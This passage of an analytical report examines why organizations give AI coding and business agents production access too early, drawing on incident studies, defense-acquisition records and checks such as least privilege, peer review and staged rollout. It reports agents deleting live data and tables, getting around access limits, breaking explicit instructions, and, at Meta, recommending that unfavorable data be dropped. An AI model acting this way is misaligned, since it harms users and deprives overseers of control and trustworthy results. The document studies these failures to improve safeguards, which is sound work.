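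"Misconfigured access controls" is less useful for explaining how the agent came to be there. The NTSB looked beyond the operator's inattention in Tempe, and one can likewise accept that a broad role caused the Kiro outage and still ask why an agent was working under that role. Somebody might have seen it perform well, managers might have wanted more use, or months of uneventful work might have made everyone relax, and the access-control explanation is compatible with all three.

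In some cases, nobody may have made a new decision to give the agent access. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that an agent on someone's own computer runs with that person's privileges. A company that gives a coding agent to a thousand engineers therefore connects it to a thousand sets of permissions, each approved with a human in mind. Access can be premature even if nobody thought about granting it.

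### What three collections of incidents record

Five stories that reached the news are a poor sample. Researchers have published larger collections of incidents, mostly from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. People file reports when something goes wrong, so these collections can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they could in principle show how agents got their access.

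The largest study, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), gathered 16,586 reports about 13 AI coding systems and used votes from three language models to select 789 that described safety problems. Three people read those reports and confirmed 547 genuine failures. They rated 326 of these (60%) as high or critical on a five-point scale, where the top score means immediate and irreversible harm. The most common kind of failure was breaking an explicit instruction (221 cases), followed by destructive operations (134) and getting around access limits (100). A report can count in more than one category.

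A developer asked Claude Code to set up a cloud database for a small development dataset, and the agent chose an enterprise-grade one that cost $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. A demonstration of that job would have looked fine, because the database worked.

Al Hasan and Biswas also coded signs of autonomy, such as whether the agent had permission to write files or ran commands by itself. They did not try to infer what users intended, because reports often leave out the exact prompts. The collection therefore records that an agent had access, but not why.

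Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, and studied the consequences in 207 of them. Of those, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm and 49 were demonstrations of how an attacker could cause harm. Where the operation was known, 44% of cases involved overwriting or altering files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. They labeled the first 100 reports by hand, and an AI agent then labeled all 290 for them to review.

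Zhong and colleagues list causes for all 290 reports, including what the user did. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 28, compaction had removed the user's instruction, as happened to Yue. The researchers explain the 80 by saying that users accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. This supports the view that people grant autonomy because of daily annoyance, but it is the researchers' interpretation of a group of reports, and they don't count how many users gave that reason or any other.

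Some individual reports explain how the agent got its access. A Cursor user turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In another case, a Google agent wiped a user's drive. The user warned others not to use its "turbo mode", at least when starting out, and, according to Tom's Hardware, said they still loved Google.

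*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) is the smallest collection but the most relevant, because it examines what people were relying on when they let a coding agent continue without asking again. Yan ranked 1,161 reports about Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, screened 106, and reconstructed 30 episodes in detail.

| What the person relied on | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The product's documentation or interface | 12 |
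| An expectation with no other stated basis | 7 |
| An instruction they had written | 5 |
| A control they had set up | 5 |
| The agent's past behavior | 1 |

Only one person in the last row pointed to the agent's record, but this is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that trust grows through use. Yan included a report only if it stated what the person expected the agent to be allowed to do. Someone who had stopped worrying would have no broken promise to complain about and might never file a report. Habit can also make people less likely, without their noticing, to check what the documentation says.

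The study is more informative about the access-control explanation. The person had understood a firm control correctly and seen it fail anyway in only three of the 30 episodes. In one of these, a Gemini CLI user had written rules against dangerous commands and confirmed that all 14 were active, but the agent then twice deleted a branch, a separate line of work on the code. In 17 episodes, the control existed, but the person couldn't see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. PocketOS's token resembles these cases in that its name and purpose gave no hint of its powers. "User error" is a harsh description of such cases, at least when the vendor designed the control that the user misread.

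Yan says that these counts can't show how common each problem is. She did all the coding alone, skipped a planned check of her own consistency, and chose episodes that were rich in detail. She also asks only about what happens after the person has handed over the work. None of the three collections systematically records why anyone gave the agent its access.

### Which view each case fits

| Case | Best fit | What nobody has published |
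|---|---|---|
| Replit | Early success explains Lemkin's enthusiasm; vendor incentives may explain the default access | Why Replit let an agent in development reach live data |
| Kiro | Money and competition, on circumstantial evidence | Whether the 80% goal affected permissions, and whether anyone approved the deletion |
| Yue's inbox | Trust that grew through use | How many messages the agent deleted |
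| PocketOS | None clearly; Crane himself blames an industry in a hurry | What the company had seen the agent do before it worked near live credentials |
| Television edit | Too uncertain to classify | Independent evidence of whether an agent was on the server |

None of these cases includes a presenter's demonstration. Lemkin most resembles a buyer won over by a good performance, but he chose the tasks himself, and the agent's access to live data came with the product. His enthusiasm can't have caused that access, though it may explain why he kept building on the service. He also resumed work the day after the deletion, despite strong evidence that the agent was unreliable. Either his beliefs about reliability mattered less to him than they would if the first view were right, or he wanted to see what would happen next while an audience watched.

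The PocketOS incident shows a trace of the first view's mistake. HotHardware reports that Crane stressed he was running Anthropic's flagship model and not a "discount setup". In answering people who might say he had bought a cheap tool, he treated a model's general ability as a reason to expect safe behavior. Nothing suggests that this belief led to the token being in the file.

Of the four cases, Yue's fits the third view most clearly. A small success came first and wider access followed, and she named her own mistake. Her case also put the least at stake for anyone else, since she was one person experimenting with her own mail.

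Incident reports can't show when autonomy was granted too late, but they contain some signs that too much caution can backfire. Yan found three episodes in which software blocked something the user had clearly authorized, including deletions under a setting called "full access". Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked legitimate tests and builds, and users who switched the sandbox off entirely because of repeated requests to run the work outside it. This left those users with less protection than a looser sandbox would have.

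Some of the missing evidence probably exists. Large cloud services usually log who created a role or token and when, and Amazon says it reviews every incident through an internal process called Correction of Error. Amazon has published only its conclusion about the Kiro outage, but a review could show who gave the employee those permissions, whether they did so before or after Kiro's launch, and what reason they wrote down, if any.

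## Whether adoption led by demonstrations predicts later failure

Nobody can tell from incident reports alone whether demonstrations lead to failure, because the reports leave out every deployment in which nothing went wrong. Adoption is demonstration-led if an organization decides mainly on what it has seen a system do, and record-led if it decides mainly on measured results from repeated trials or past service. The claim to test is that demonstration-led deployments fail more often than similar record-led ones with equal use. Two deployments are similar if the agents do the same kind of work and a mistake does about as much harm in each. Equal use matters because an agent that issues ten times as many refunds has ten times as many chances to get one wrong.

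Most record-led buyers have probably watched a demonstration too. The retailer that bought its agent after seeing the kettle refund belongs in the record-led group, because it kept the prompts until it had counted errors over 18,000 refunds and used that count to decide how much autonomy to give the agent.

### Abandoned projects, poor returns and harmful incidents

People use "failure" for three different outcomes. The retailer might abandon its refund agent after two months. It might keep the agent for years but save $10,000 a year instead of the $45,000 it expected. Or the agent might issue duplicate refunds over a weekend. MD Anderson abandoned its Watson project without ever using the system on patients. Michigan kept MiDAS running while it wrongly accused thousands of people, so a survey that counted only abandoned projects as failures would have counted MiDAS as a success.

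A high rate of one outcome can also lower the rate of another. Suppose every refund agent has a 0.5% chance of causing a harmful incident each month. If all the record-led retailers keep their agents for a year, 5.8% of them will have an incident. If half the demonstration-led retailers stop using theirs after three months and the rest continue for the year, about 3.7% of that group will have one. Demonstration-led adoption then looks safer, although the agents are equally dangerous while they run. Counting incidents per month of operation would correct this.

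### Why incident lists cannot answer the question

Suppose 800 of 1,000 deployments were demonstration-led and 200 were not, and 5% of each group failed. That makes 40 failures in the first group and 10 in the second. Someone who looks only at the 50 failures will find that 80% followed a demonstration, even though the failure rate was the same in both groups.

The same 50 failures are compatible with quite different conclusions, depending on how many deployments of each kind there were:

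| Demonstration-led deployments out of 1,000 | Their failure rate (40 failures) | Failure rate of the others (10 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 2% |
| 800 | 5% | 5% |
| 900 | 4.4% | 10% |

With D demonstration-led deployments and R record-led ones, the ratio of the two failure rates is

(40/D) ÷ (10/R) = 4 × R/D

Nobody has published R or D for software agents. An incident list can supply only the 4, and even that number is unknown because existing collections rarely record how an agent got its access.

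Better record-keeping could also bias the count. A retailer that measured its agent before adopting it probably still measures it afterwards, and will notice underpaid refunds that a less careful retailer misses. If both groups fail equally often but the demonstration-led retailers notice only half as many of their failures, record-led adoption will seem twice as risky.

### Weapons programs with mature and immature technology

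The closest evidence comes from weapons buying, where there are records of what buyers knew when they committed to a program. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, checks how well a weapon's critical technologies worked when the Pentagon began developing it, then tracks how far the program overran. GAO calls a technology mature if someone has shown it working in a realistic environment. Its *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) assessed 62 programs, and only 16% of them had started with all their critical technologies mature.

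| Average growth over the first full estimate | Mature technology at the start | Immature technology at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost, weighted by program cost | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| Development cost, each program counted equally | 7% | 56% |
| Cost per unit, weighted by program cost | Under 1% | 30% |
| Cost per unit, each program counted equally | 21% | 31% |

Programs with mature technology also ran less than a month late on average, compared with more than 20 months for the others. Every comparison favors waiting for the technology to work, but the size of the advantage depends on the averaging method. The weighted averages mostly reflect a few huge programs. When each program counts equally, the gap in unit cost shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 10. The mature group can't have included more than about ten programs, so one or two unusual ones could have shifted its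 average a lot.

The Pentagon's standard was looser than GAO's and required a demonstration in a "relevant" environment, which can be a good simulation. Programs that met it overran their development estimates by about 8.4%. This group includes the programs that also met GAO's standard, which overran by 2.6%, so those that met only the Pentagon's must have overrun by more than 8.4%. This suggests that a demonstration is a better predictor when its conditions are closer to real use.

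Immature technology may not have caused the overruns, however. A program to build something entirely new is likely to start with unproven technology and to cost more than expected, and waiting might not have helped. Tight budgets are another possible explanation. The Pentagon's *Performance of Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015) summarizes research in which unit costs grew by about 30% on programs that set their first estimates when money was tight, and by about 10% on the rest. Tight budgets could lead managers both to promise a low price and to skip early testing, in which case the overrun and the missing tests would have the same cause.

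Later analyses have been less consistent. In 2018, GAO ran what it called an exploratory statistical analysis on 15 programs, which it expanded to 17 the next year. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* for 2019 listed mature technology among three practices associated with significantly lower cost and schedule growth. The *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) did not list mature technology as a significant practice, but it did list testing a prototype of the whole system before the main design review. Schedules grew by 13.3% in programs that had done so and by 43.2% in those that had not.

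A naval officer repeated the test in a master's thesis. Heard (2022), in *Defense Acquisition Best Practices*, used 34 recent programs and found no significant link between mature technology at the start and any of five outcomes, including development cost, unit cost and delay. He had enough data for ten tests in all, and one was significant: programs that had finished at least 90% of their engineering drawings by the design review had smaller delays. If none of the practices mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be

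1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Heard concludes that his thesis supports GAO's approach, which is a generous reading of his results. But with only 34 programs, some with missing data, he could easily have missed a real effect.

GAO blamed the worsening performance of newer programs on their failure to gather enough knowledge early. In *Annual Weapons Acquisition Assessment*, Peter Levine (2019) of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the government, objected that GAO gave no data showing that low-knowledge contracts accounted for a disproportionate share of the cost growth. He added that costs had fallen that year if one allows for larger orders. But he accepts that earlier GAO reports showed knowledge and performance improving together after a reform law.

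GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2022) still reported a correlation between early knowledge and better results. The July 2026 edition found that 18 of 40 programs on a fast-track route had begun with immature technology. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require mature technology at the start or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. The weapons record makes it plausible that committing too early leads to overruns, but it doesn't show how much of an overrun an earlier test would have prevented.

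### The Pentagon's demonstrations and the Predator

In 1994 the Pentagon began a program of Advanced Concept Technology Demonstrations to get new equipment to troops faster and more cheaply. These were more like pilot programs than demonstrations, because military operators tried the equipment in realistic settings. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2002) looked at 24 projects that evaluators had judged militarily useful and found that 21 had delivered at least some technology to users.

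The figure of 21 out of 24 is weaker evidence for demonstrations than it appears, because it leaves out projects that evaluators had judged useless and because equipment can reach users without working well. GAO also warned that evaluators may not have judged usefulness consistently. It recommended that the Pentagon adopt specific criteria so that decisions to go ahead would rest on enough knowledge.

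The Predator drone was among the first of these projects. By GAO's count, the Pentagon had cancelled at least nine drone programs since the Vietnam War after spending $4 billion on them. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1999) credits the new approach with better-informed decisions. The Predator's technology was already considered mature in 1994, but the Pentagon wanted to see whether the aircraft met users' needs before committing to it. Prototypes flew over Bosnia in 1995 and 1996, and the military used the drone again in the Kosovo conflict.

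In the autumn of 2001 the Pentagon's testing office concluded that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* lists poor accuracy in locating targets among the complaints. The testers also said that many known flaws remained and that users worked around them, for example by flying only in perfect weather, according to AccessWDUN. The military had lost about 20 Predators since the program began, though an Air Force official said that most went down over enemy territory.

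The military still used the Predator widely and armed it with missiles. The testers and the military may both have been right, because testers ask whether a system meets its specification, while a commander may ask whether it is better than sending a pilot or having no pictures at all. Losing a Predator was also fairly cheap. The testing office's own entry, DOT&E's *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, describes the aircraft as "attritable" and prices it at under $3.5 million. In a Pentagon briefing reproduced by FAS, an official explains that the word means the military can accept losing some, especially when the alternative is losing a crew.

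Before the drone was armed, an error in locating a target might spoil a surveillance flight. Afterward, the same error could help kill the wrong person. The years of surveillance over the Balkans were good evidence that the drone was ready for more surveillance, but much weaker evidence that it was ready for missile strikes. A retailer makes a similar leap if it lets an agent pay refunds because the agent has been good at reading orders.

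The Predator is therefore a poor example of a system adopted on demonstrations alone, because it had a service record and the military expanded its role despite a bad test. This was not unusual. In fiscal year 2004, the testing office, DOT&E, reported on 14 systems and judged seven not operationally suitable. It also complained that more unsuitable systems were going into the field. Decision-makers had the test results and went ahead anyway, which fits the view that incentives matter more than mistaken beliefs, although these decision-makers also had wars to fight.

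### What carries over to software agents

GAO's method applies to software agents better than its numbers do. GAO records what buyers knew at a fixed decision point and follows both the programs that went well and those that didn't. Organizations could do the same for agents by noting, on the day they grant production access, how many runs they had measured and whose cases those runs used. The advantage of realistic testing probably applies to agents too, since a refund agent that works on tidy sample orders hasn't yet been tested on difficult ones.

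The cost figures don't apply to the retailer, which buys a finished product at a listed price. Weapons programs overrun because the government pays to develop something that doesn't exist yet. The outcomes GAO measured, late delivery and extra cost, correspond to disappointing returns. They provide almost no evidence about harmful incidents, which are the main worry with production access.

The timescales also differ. The Pentagon's largest programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, so a year of extra testing is a modest delay. An agent can get access in an afternoon, and the model being tested may be replaced before a year-long trial ends. Failures also spread differently. Losing one Predator leaves the others flying, but a bad update can make every copy of a refund agent pay twice on the same day. The limited damage from one mistake is a good reason to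 tolerate it only if other copies don't make the same mistake.

### The figures on failed AI pilots

In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project. According to Fortune (2025), about 5% of pilots had achieved rapid revenue growth, while most had little or no measurable effect on profit.

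NANDA's sample was small for such a sweeping figure. Its report describes interviews with people at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. Fortune's early story instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The report counted a project as a success only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. By that definition, an agent that paid every refund correctly but saved little money would count as a failure.

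The 95% failure rate also counts organizations that never ran a pilot. In NANDA's chart, 60% of organizations had investigated task-specific AI tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. A quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, which makes the failure rate among them 75%. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticizes the calculation and quotes a call by the academic Kevin Werbach for NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. A later Fortune column pointed out that NANDA builds protocols for agents and might have an incentive to suggest that companies' current methods don't work.

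In June 2025 Gartner, which sells research and advice to technology buyers, predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. The forecast still has a year to run, though people often quote it as if Gartner had counted cancelled projects. The poll in the same announcement asked 3,412 webinar attendees how much their organizations had invested in agents.

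A later survey by the consultancy Deloitte (2026), which also sells advice on AI, found movement in the other direction, from experiments into production. A quarter of respondents said their organizations had put at least 40% of their AI experiments into production, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. Deloitte presents this as progress, and for many of the companies it may be. But the measure doesn't show whether the systems were ready for production, since a company that connected every agent to its live systems straight after the demonstration would score 100%.

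A company may stop a pilot because the pilot correctly showed that an agent was unreliable. Suppose a retailer pilots ten agents, of which only three are reliable enough to use. It keeps those three, stops six of the unreliable ones and keeps the seventh by mistake. Its pilots have a 60% failure rate, and one of its four live agents is unreliable. A rival that adopts all ten without pilots has no failed pilots, but seven of its live agents are unreliable.

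Some stopped pilots are real failures. A company may give up a good agent because the budget ran out or because nobody had time to connect it to the order system, and those who think organizations delegate too slowly would rightly count this as a loss. A survey would have to ask why each pilot stopped to identify these failures. Two of Gartner's three reasons for cancellation illustrate the difference, since stopping a project over inadequate risk controls may prevent an accident, while rising costs often have nothing to do with safety.

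### A comparison that would settle the matter

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to link the evidence that persuaded organizations to adopt agents with what happened afterwards. Chen and Stratton studied AI coding tools at the necessary scale, but they did not compare firms by what had persuaded them to adopt the tools.

A useful study would enroll organizations on the day they grant an agent production access, before anyone knows how it will turn out. Researchers would record which demonstrations the buyers had watched, how many runs they had measured, and who had picked the cases. They would then follow every deployment for a year or more, including abandoned ones, and measure abandonment, financial return and harmful incidents separately. They would also need to audit a random sample of each agent's actions themselves, so that organizations with good logs don't seem to fail more often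 just because they record more of their failures.

Even if this study found fewer incidents at organizations that measured an agent for 90 days, the measuring might explain little of the difference. Organizations that careful probably also keep good backups and limit their passwords. Researchers could compare organizations with similar security practices, but they would never be sure they had matched them on everything that matters.

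A vendor could remove the doubt with a randomized trial in which all new customers see the same demonstration and get the same agent. Half could connect the agent to live systems whenever they liked, as they can now. The other half would first have to run it for 30 days on their own cases, with a person approving each action, and read a report of its errors. Random assignment would put careful organizations in both groups.

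The number of customers needed depends on which outcome the vendor wants to study. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Outcome over a year | Rates to tell apart | Customers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned project | 30% and 40% | About 350 |
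| Harmful incident of any size | 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| Serious incident | 0.5% and 1% | About 4,700 |

The rates are invented, but large vendors have enough customers for any of these trials. A smaller vendor could instead count wrong payments, which are more frequent, if they turn out to predict serious incidents.

The main comparison should match deployments on the work and the volume but let permissions vary. A demonstration could do harm by persuading managers to grant an agent wider permissions, such as permission to move money, and comparing only agents with equal permissions would hide that harm. A second comparison, among agents with equal permissions, would help to explain the result. If demonstration-led deployments did worse in the first comparison but no worse in the second, the extra permissions would be the likely reason, and a spending cap on the refund agent might protect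 the retailer about as well as a longer trial.

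## Which organizational checks slow the handover

A spending cap limits how much a refund agent can pay out, whether the manager dropped the approval prompts because of a demonstration, a bonus or months of uneventful approvals. Organizations can therefore choose checks without first determining why early handovers happen. There is little evidence on how well the checks work, and much of it comes from organizations describing their own practice.

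### Trials with a pass mark fixed in advance

The first check comes before the agent has any access. The retailer writes down how many refunds will count, who will judge them and what result is good enough, and then tries the agent on many of its own refunds. It sets these terms first because the people running a trial usually want it to succeed. If the pass mark is 100 refunds in a row without an error, an agent that gets 2% wrong has a 13% chance of passing. If the manager can look through ten batches of 100 and report the best one, the chance rises to 76%.

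Something similar happened at Meta, where an agent helps staff with A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of a product. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that some experimenters asked the agent to find any seven-day period with a statistically significant result, or a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date. In some sessions the agent itself recommended dropping readings from unfavorable days. Searching for a favorable result used to take an analyst hours and now takes seconds. Meta audits finished sessions for these requests and leaves launch decisions to people, who are supposed to use criteria set before the experiment began. A manager who wants a refund agent to pass has the same motive as these experimenters, although they were testing product changes rather than agents.

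Meta tests the agent itself in much the same way. Experts write questions with known answers, and the agent works on them with simulated tools, so changes in live data can't affect the score. One set of cases runs every day to catch updates that break something. Engineers write another set before building the behavior it tests. Daley and colleagues don't say whether a failed case has ever delayed a release.

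A pass mark also needs a rule, set in advance, about whose judgment counts. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a pilot, begun in 2026, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, physicians agreed with 91% of its renewals in the first months, and with 97% after a second physician had reviewed the cases. This record would meet a 95% pass mark only if the second review counts. The second figure may well be fairer, since first reviewers make mistakes too, but a company allowed to choose after seeing the results would choose it whether or not it was fairer.

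A trial takes staff time and delays the savings. It is also easy to skip, because a payment system accepts the agent's password whether or not anyone ran a trial. The retailer could prevent this by having its IT department issue the password only after it receives the trial results.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

When an organization grants access, it can separate test systems from live ones, give the agent only the permissions its task needs, make its credentials expire, and name a person responsible for them. Replit began separating its test and live databases only after its agent had deleted live data.

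Least privilege can apply to an agent's tools as well as its passwords. Meta's agent at first wrote its own Python code to reach the company's services. Daley and colleagues replaced most of this code with commands that accept only certain inputs and reject malformed requests before anything runs. They did this for speed and reliability, but it also means the agent can do far fewer things. The retailer could give its agent a command that refunds an order up to the price paid, and no other access to the payment system.

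The narrower tools rule out some analyses, though this is perhaps a smaller loss than Meta's engineers would have guessed. They had hoped for automated decisions and even automated ideas for experiments, but almost half of the requests were for fetching results.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent can make a mistake with them. If the refund agent needs the payment system for ten minutes a day, a credential that works only during those minutes is usable for 1/144 as long as a permanent one. The token that PocketOS's agent found would have been harmless if it had expired after its original job. But somebody has to run the service that issues the credentials, and an overnight job can stop halfway if its credential expires. Engineers who have had that happen tend to ask for longer lifetimes, which reduce the protection.

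A named owner is useful mainly if the agent has its own account, so that there is something definite to own. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes a workplace agent with its own account that more than 20 teams at a large technology company had adopted. An administrator on each team chose which folders, documents and bug lists the agent could use, and the team could withdraw that access at any time. Interviews with 17 users revealed a sense that the agent should earn its independence gradually instead of having it from the start, so the wish for caution doesn't come only from security departments. The study doesn't show whether the teams that felt this way gave the agent less access.

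### Three developers with production access

These limits can fail in combination even when each looks reasonable alone. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off their coding agents' approval prompts because the prompts slowed them down. Their development environments also held credentials for the company's production databases. While debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from those databases.

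Both deleted tables were scratch tables that the developer had recently created and meant to rebuild. The company lost no data, and it didn't count the deletions as security incidents because they matched the intended work. But nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting a table of customer accounts. Switching off prompts may be sensible on a test system, and a careful developer may need a production password. Combining the two gave the agents autonomy prematurely, unless the team had evidence about them that the paper leaves out.

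Security teams track flaws in software products through a public catalog, the CVE list, and close each one when the vendor fixes it. No catalog covers a set of settings in which every component works as designed. An alert about a deleted table doesn't help much either, because somebody sees that it was a scratch table and closes the alert. Salomon and colleagues propose a record of the standing exposure, which they call an agentic posture vulnerability. It would list:

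- the agents, credentials and systems involved, and since when;
- what the agents had authority to do, and what they could do in practice;
- the evidence, including any harmless events such as the two deletions;
- who must fix the problem, or who accepts the risk and until what date;
- the change required, and proof that it worked.

For the three developers, the paper recommends read-only access to production by default, temporary write access when a job needs it, and separate authorization before any command that changes a database's structure. The record would stay open until somebody had retested every affected setup or a named person had accepted the risk for a fixed period.

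The three authors work at a security firm and can't release the underlying records. They say the case doesn't show how common the problem is. There is also no evidence yet that keeping such a record narrows anyone's access. People could easily get around it by accepting the risk and renewing the exception every quarter, although someone would at least have to sign each renewal.

### Review where an action becomes final

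Repeated approval prompts are a weak safeguard, as Anthropic's experiment with professional testers showed. Peer review, in which a second person examines a change before it takes effect, is more likely to work if it covers only a few consequential actions. The best place for it is just before an irreversible step.

The retailer might require a second person to review only refunds above $200 and payments to a new card. If four such cases come up each day and each takes five minutes, review takes 20 minutes a day. Glancing at all 200 daily refunds for 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes and give each case a tenth as much time.

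An organization needs more evidence about an agent when it stops reviewing the agent's work, even if the work stays the same. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch first, the main questions are whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits it alone, a subtle mistake may go unnoticed until the live system fails, so the organization also needs to know how bad the agent's failures are and how consistently it behaves. The argument is conceptual and is not supported by data.

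Amazon decided to require peer review for production access after the Kiro outage, but it hasn't published data on the rule's drawbacks or what it has prevented. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents, which suggests that one drawback is delay. A team under pressure can follow the rule without properly reviewing the changes, by giving one person more to approve than anyone could read.

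A draft bill in Utah tries to rule that out for medicine. The blog post Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists five practices that would not count as meaningful review of a clinical AI system:

- checking only a sample of its outputs;
- looking at an output only once the patient already has it;
- verifying no more than that the software worked or somebody filled in the paperwork;
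- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
- using a reviewer with too many cases, too little time or too little information.

The retailer's clerk, who approves 200 refunds a day between phone calls, would probably fail the last test. Holding refunds for a day and letting a clerk cancel any that look odd would fail the fourth test. The hold still helps, since it leaves time to undo a mistake, but the retailer shouldn't describe it as approval.

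Reviewers also have reasons to agree with a machine. Nonalgorithmic reports a Brown University study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist being sued by a patient for overlooking bleeding in the patient's brain. The share of readers who sided with the patient was 56.3% when the case involved no AI and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. Reviewers who know this may defer to the AI to protect themselves. But only 48.8% sided with the patient when told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, so publishing an agent's error rate may make it safer for reviewers to disagree.

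### Staged expansion at Microsoft and in Utah

Staged expansion means widening an agent's permissions in steps, each depending on the results of the last, much as aviation regulators did with twin-engine aircraft. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes how the group that runs Microsoft Azure's network did this over about 18 months. At first an AI system recommended repairs and engineers decided. Its recommendations were 94% accurate, but getting permission for it to act alone still required extensive demonstration, a gradual increase in authority and a detailed safety analysis. The transition took five months. Over the next six months, the number of incident categories the system handled alone rose from 12 to 47.

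The network had about 3,000 incidents a day, so a system that was 94% accurate on all of them would have made 180 wrong recommendations daily. Five months looks reasonable for deciding which ones it could safely act on. Malik, however, regards distrust as the hardest barrier and complains that organizations fixate on the worst thing an AI could do, which supports the view that agents get autonomy too slowly. The paper reports no serious incident caused by the system's own actions, but it is one engineer's account of his employer's project and covers only incidents that qualified for automatic repair. The people granting permission asked for demonstrations alongside other evidence, so demonstrations were part of the safeguard here.

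Utah's second prescribing pilot, which began in October 2026, has more explicit stages. An AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments, but not for oral drugs or severe acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes without prior approval and a physician reviews its decisions daily. In the third, a physician checks a weekly sample.

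ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company's own post, gives different details. It describes two physicians independently approving each early prescription, and a monthly check of a 10% sample in the final stage. It also lists the conditions for advancing to the next stage: 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks, respectively.

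The agreement test is fairly informative. If physicians would agree with 96% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, roughly what Nolla says it had already achieved, the chance of at least 95 agreements in 100 cases is about 79%. If they would agree with only 90%, the chance is about 6%. The adverse-event test is less informative. Finding no adverse events in 100 patients is compatible with a rate as high as 3%, and acne creams so rarely cause serious harm that even a poor prescriber would probably pass.

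The older Doctronic pilot is better evidence that stages can hold an agent back. Its physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce promised in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the second phase would not begin until the first had shown consistent safety. Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) reports that a clinician was still authorizing every request in November. The delay could reflect a strict standard or slow enrollment, but either way the AI had spent at least seven months without renewing anything alone.

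Both pilots depend on agreements that lift particular state rules for a limited time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla to what its approved proposal describes, and any change needs every party's signature. The company can't disclaim liability for harm, and it must keep test systems separate from live ones where that applies. The agreement ends after 12 months unless the parties extend it, unlike a standing password, which has no end date. The state could also withdraw permission for one activity and leave the rest, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but not from surface streets.

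Even this process left out people who expected a say. The office can grant an agreement only with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board said it learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterward. The board asked for a suspension, but the pilot continued. Nolla says it worked with the medical board before launching the acne pilot.

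### Insurers, purchasing rules and government guidance

Outsiders can slow a handover too, but few of their rules bind an ordinary retailer.

| Outside check | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Utah's agreement with Nolla | Nolla, for 12 months |
| Utah's draft bill on clinical AI | Nobody, unless it becomes law |
| Insurance exclusions for generative AI | Customers whose policies contain them |
| White House rules on federal use of AI | US federal agencies |
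| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Nobody, since it is voluntary |

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Under an exclusion, the policyholder has to pay for some injuries and damage that the insurer might otherwise have covered. This gives an owner a reason to be careful but doesn't forbid anything, and the manager who switches off the prompts may never have read the policy. General liability policies mainly cover harm to other people, so they probably wouldn't have paid for the retailer's duplicate refunds even without an exclusion.

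In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterward and keep it under human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. A companion memo on how agencies buy AI reaches vendors through their contracts. Singapore's voluntary framework, published in January 2026, similarly advises companies to limit agents' access and autonomy in advance and to keep people accountable for them.

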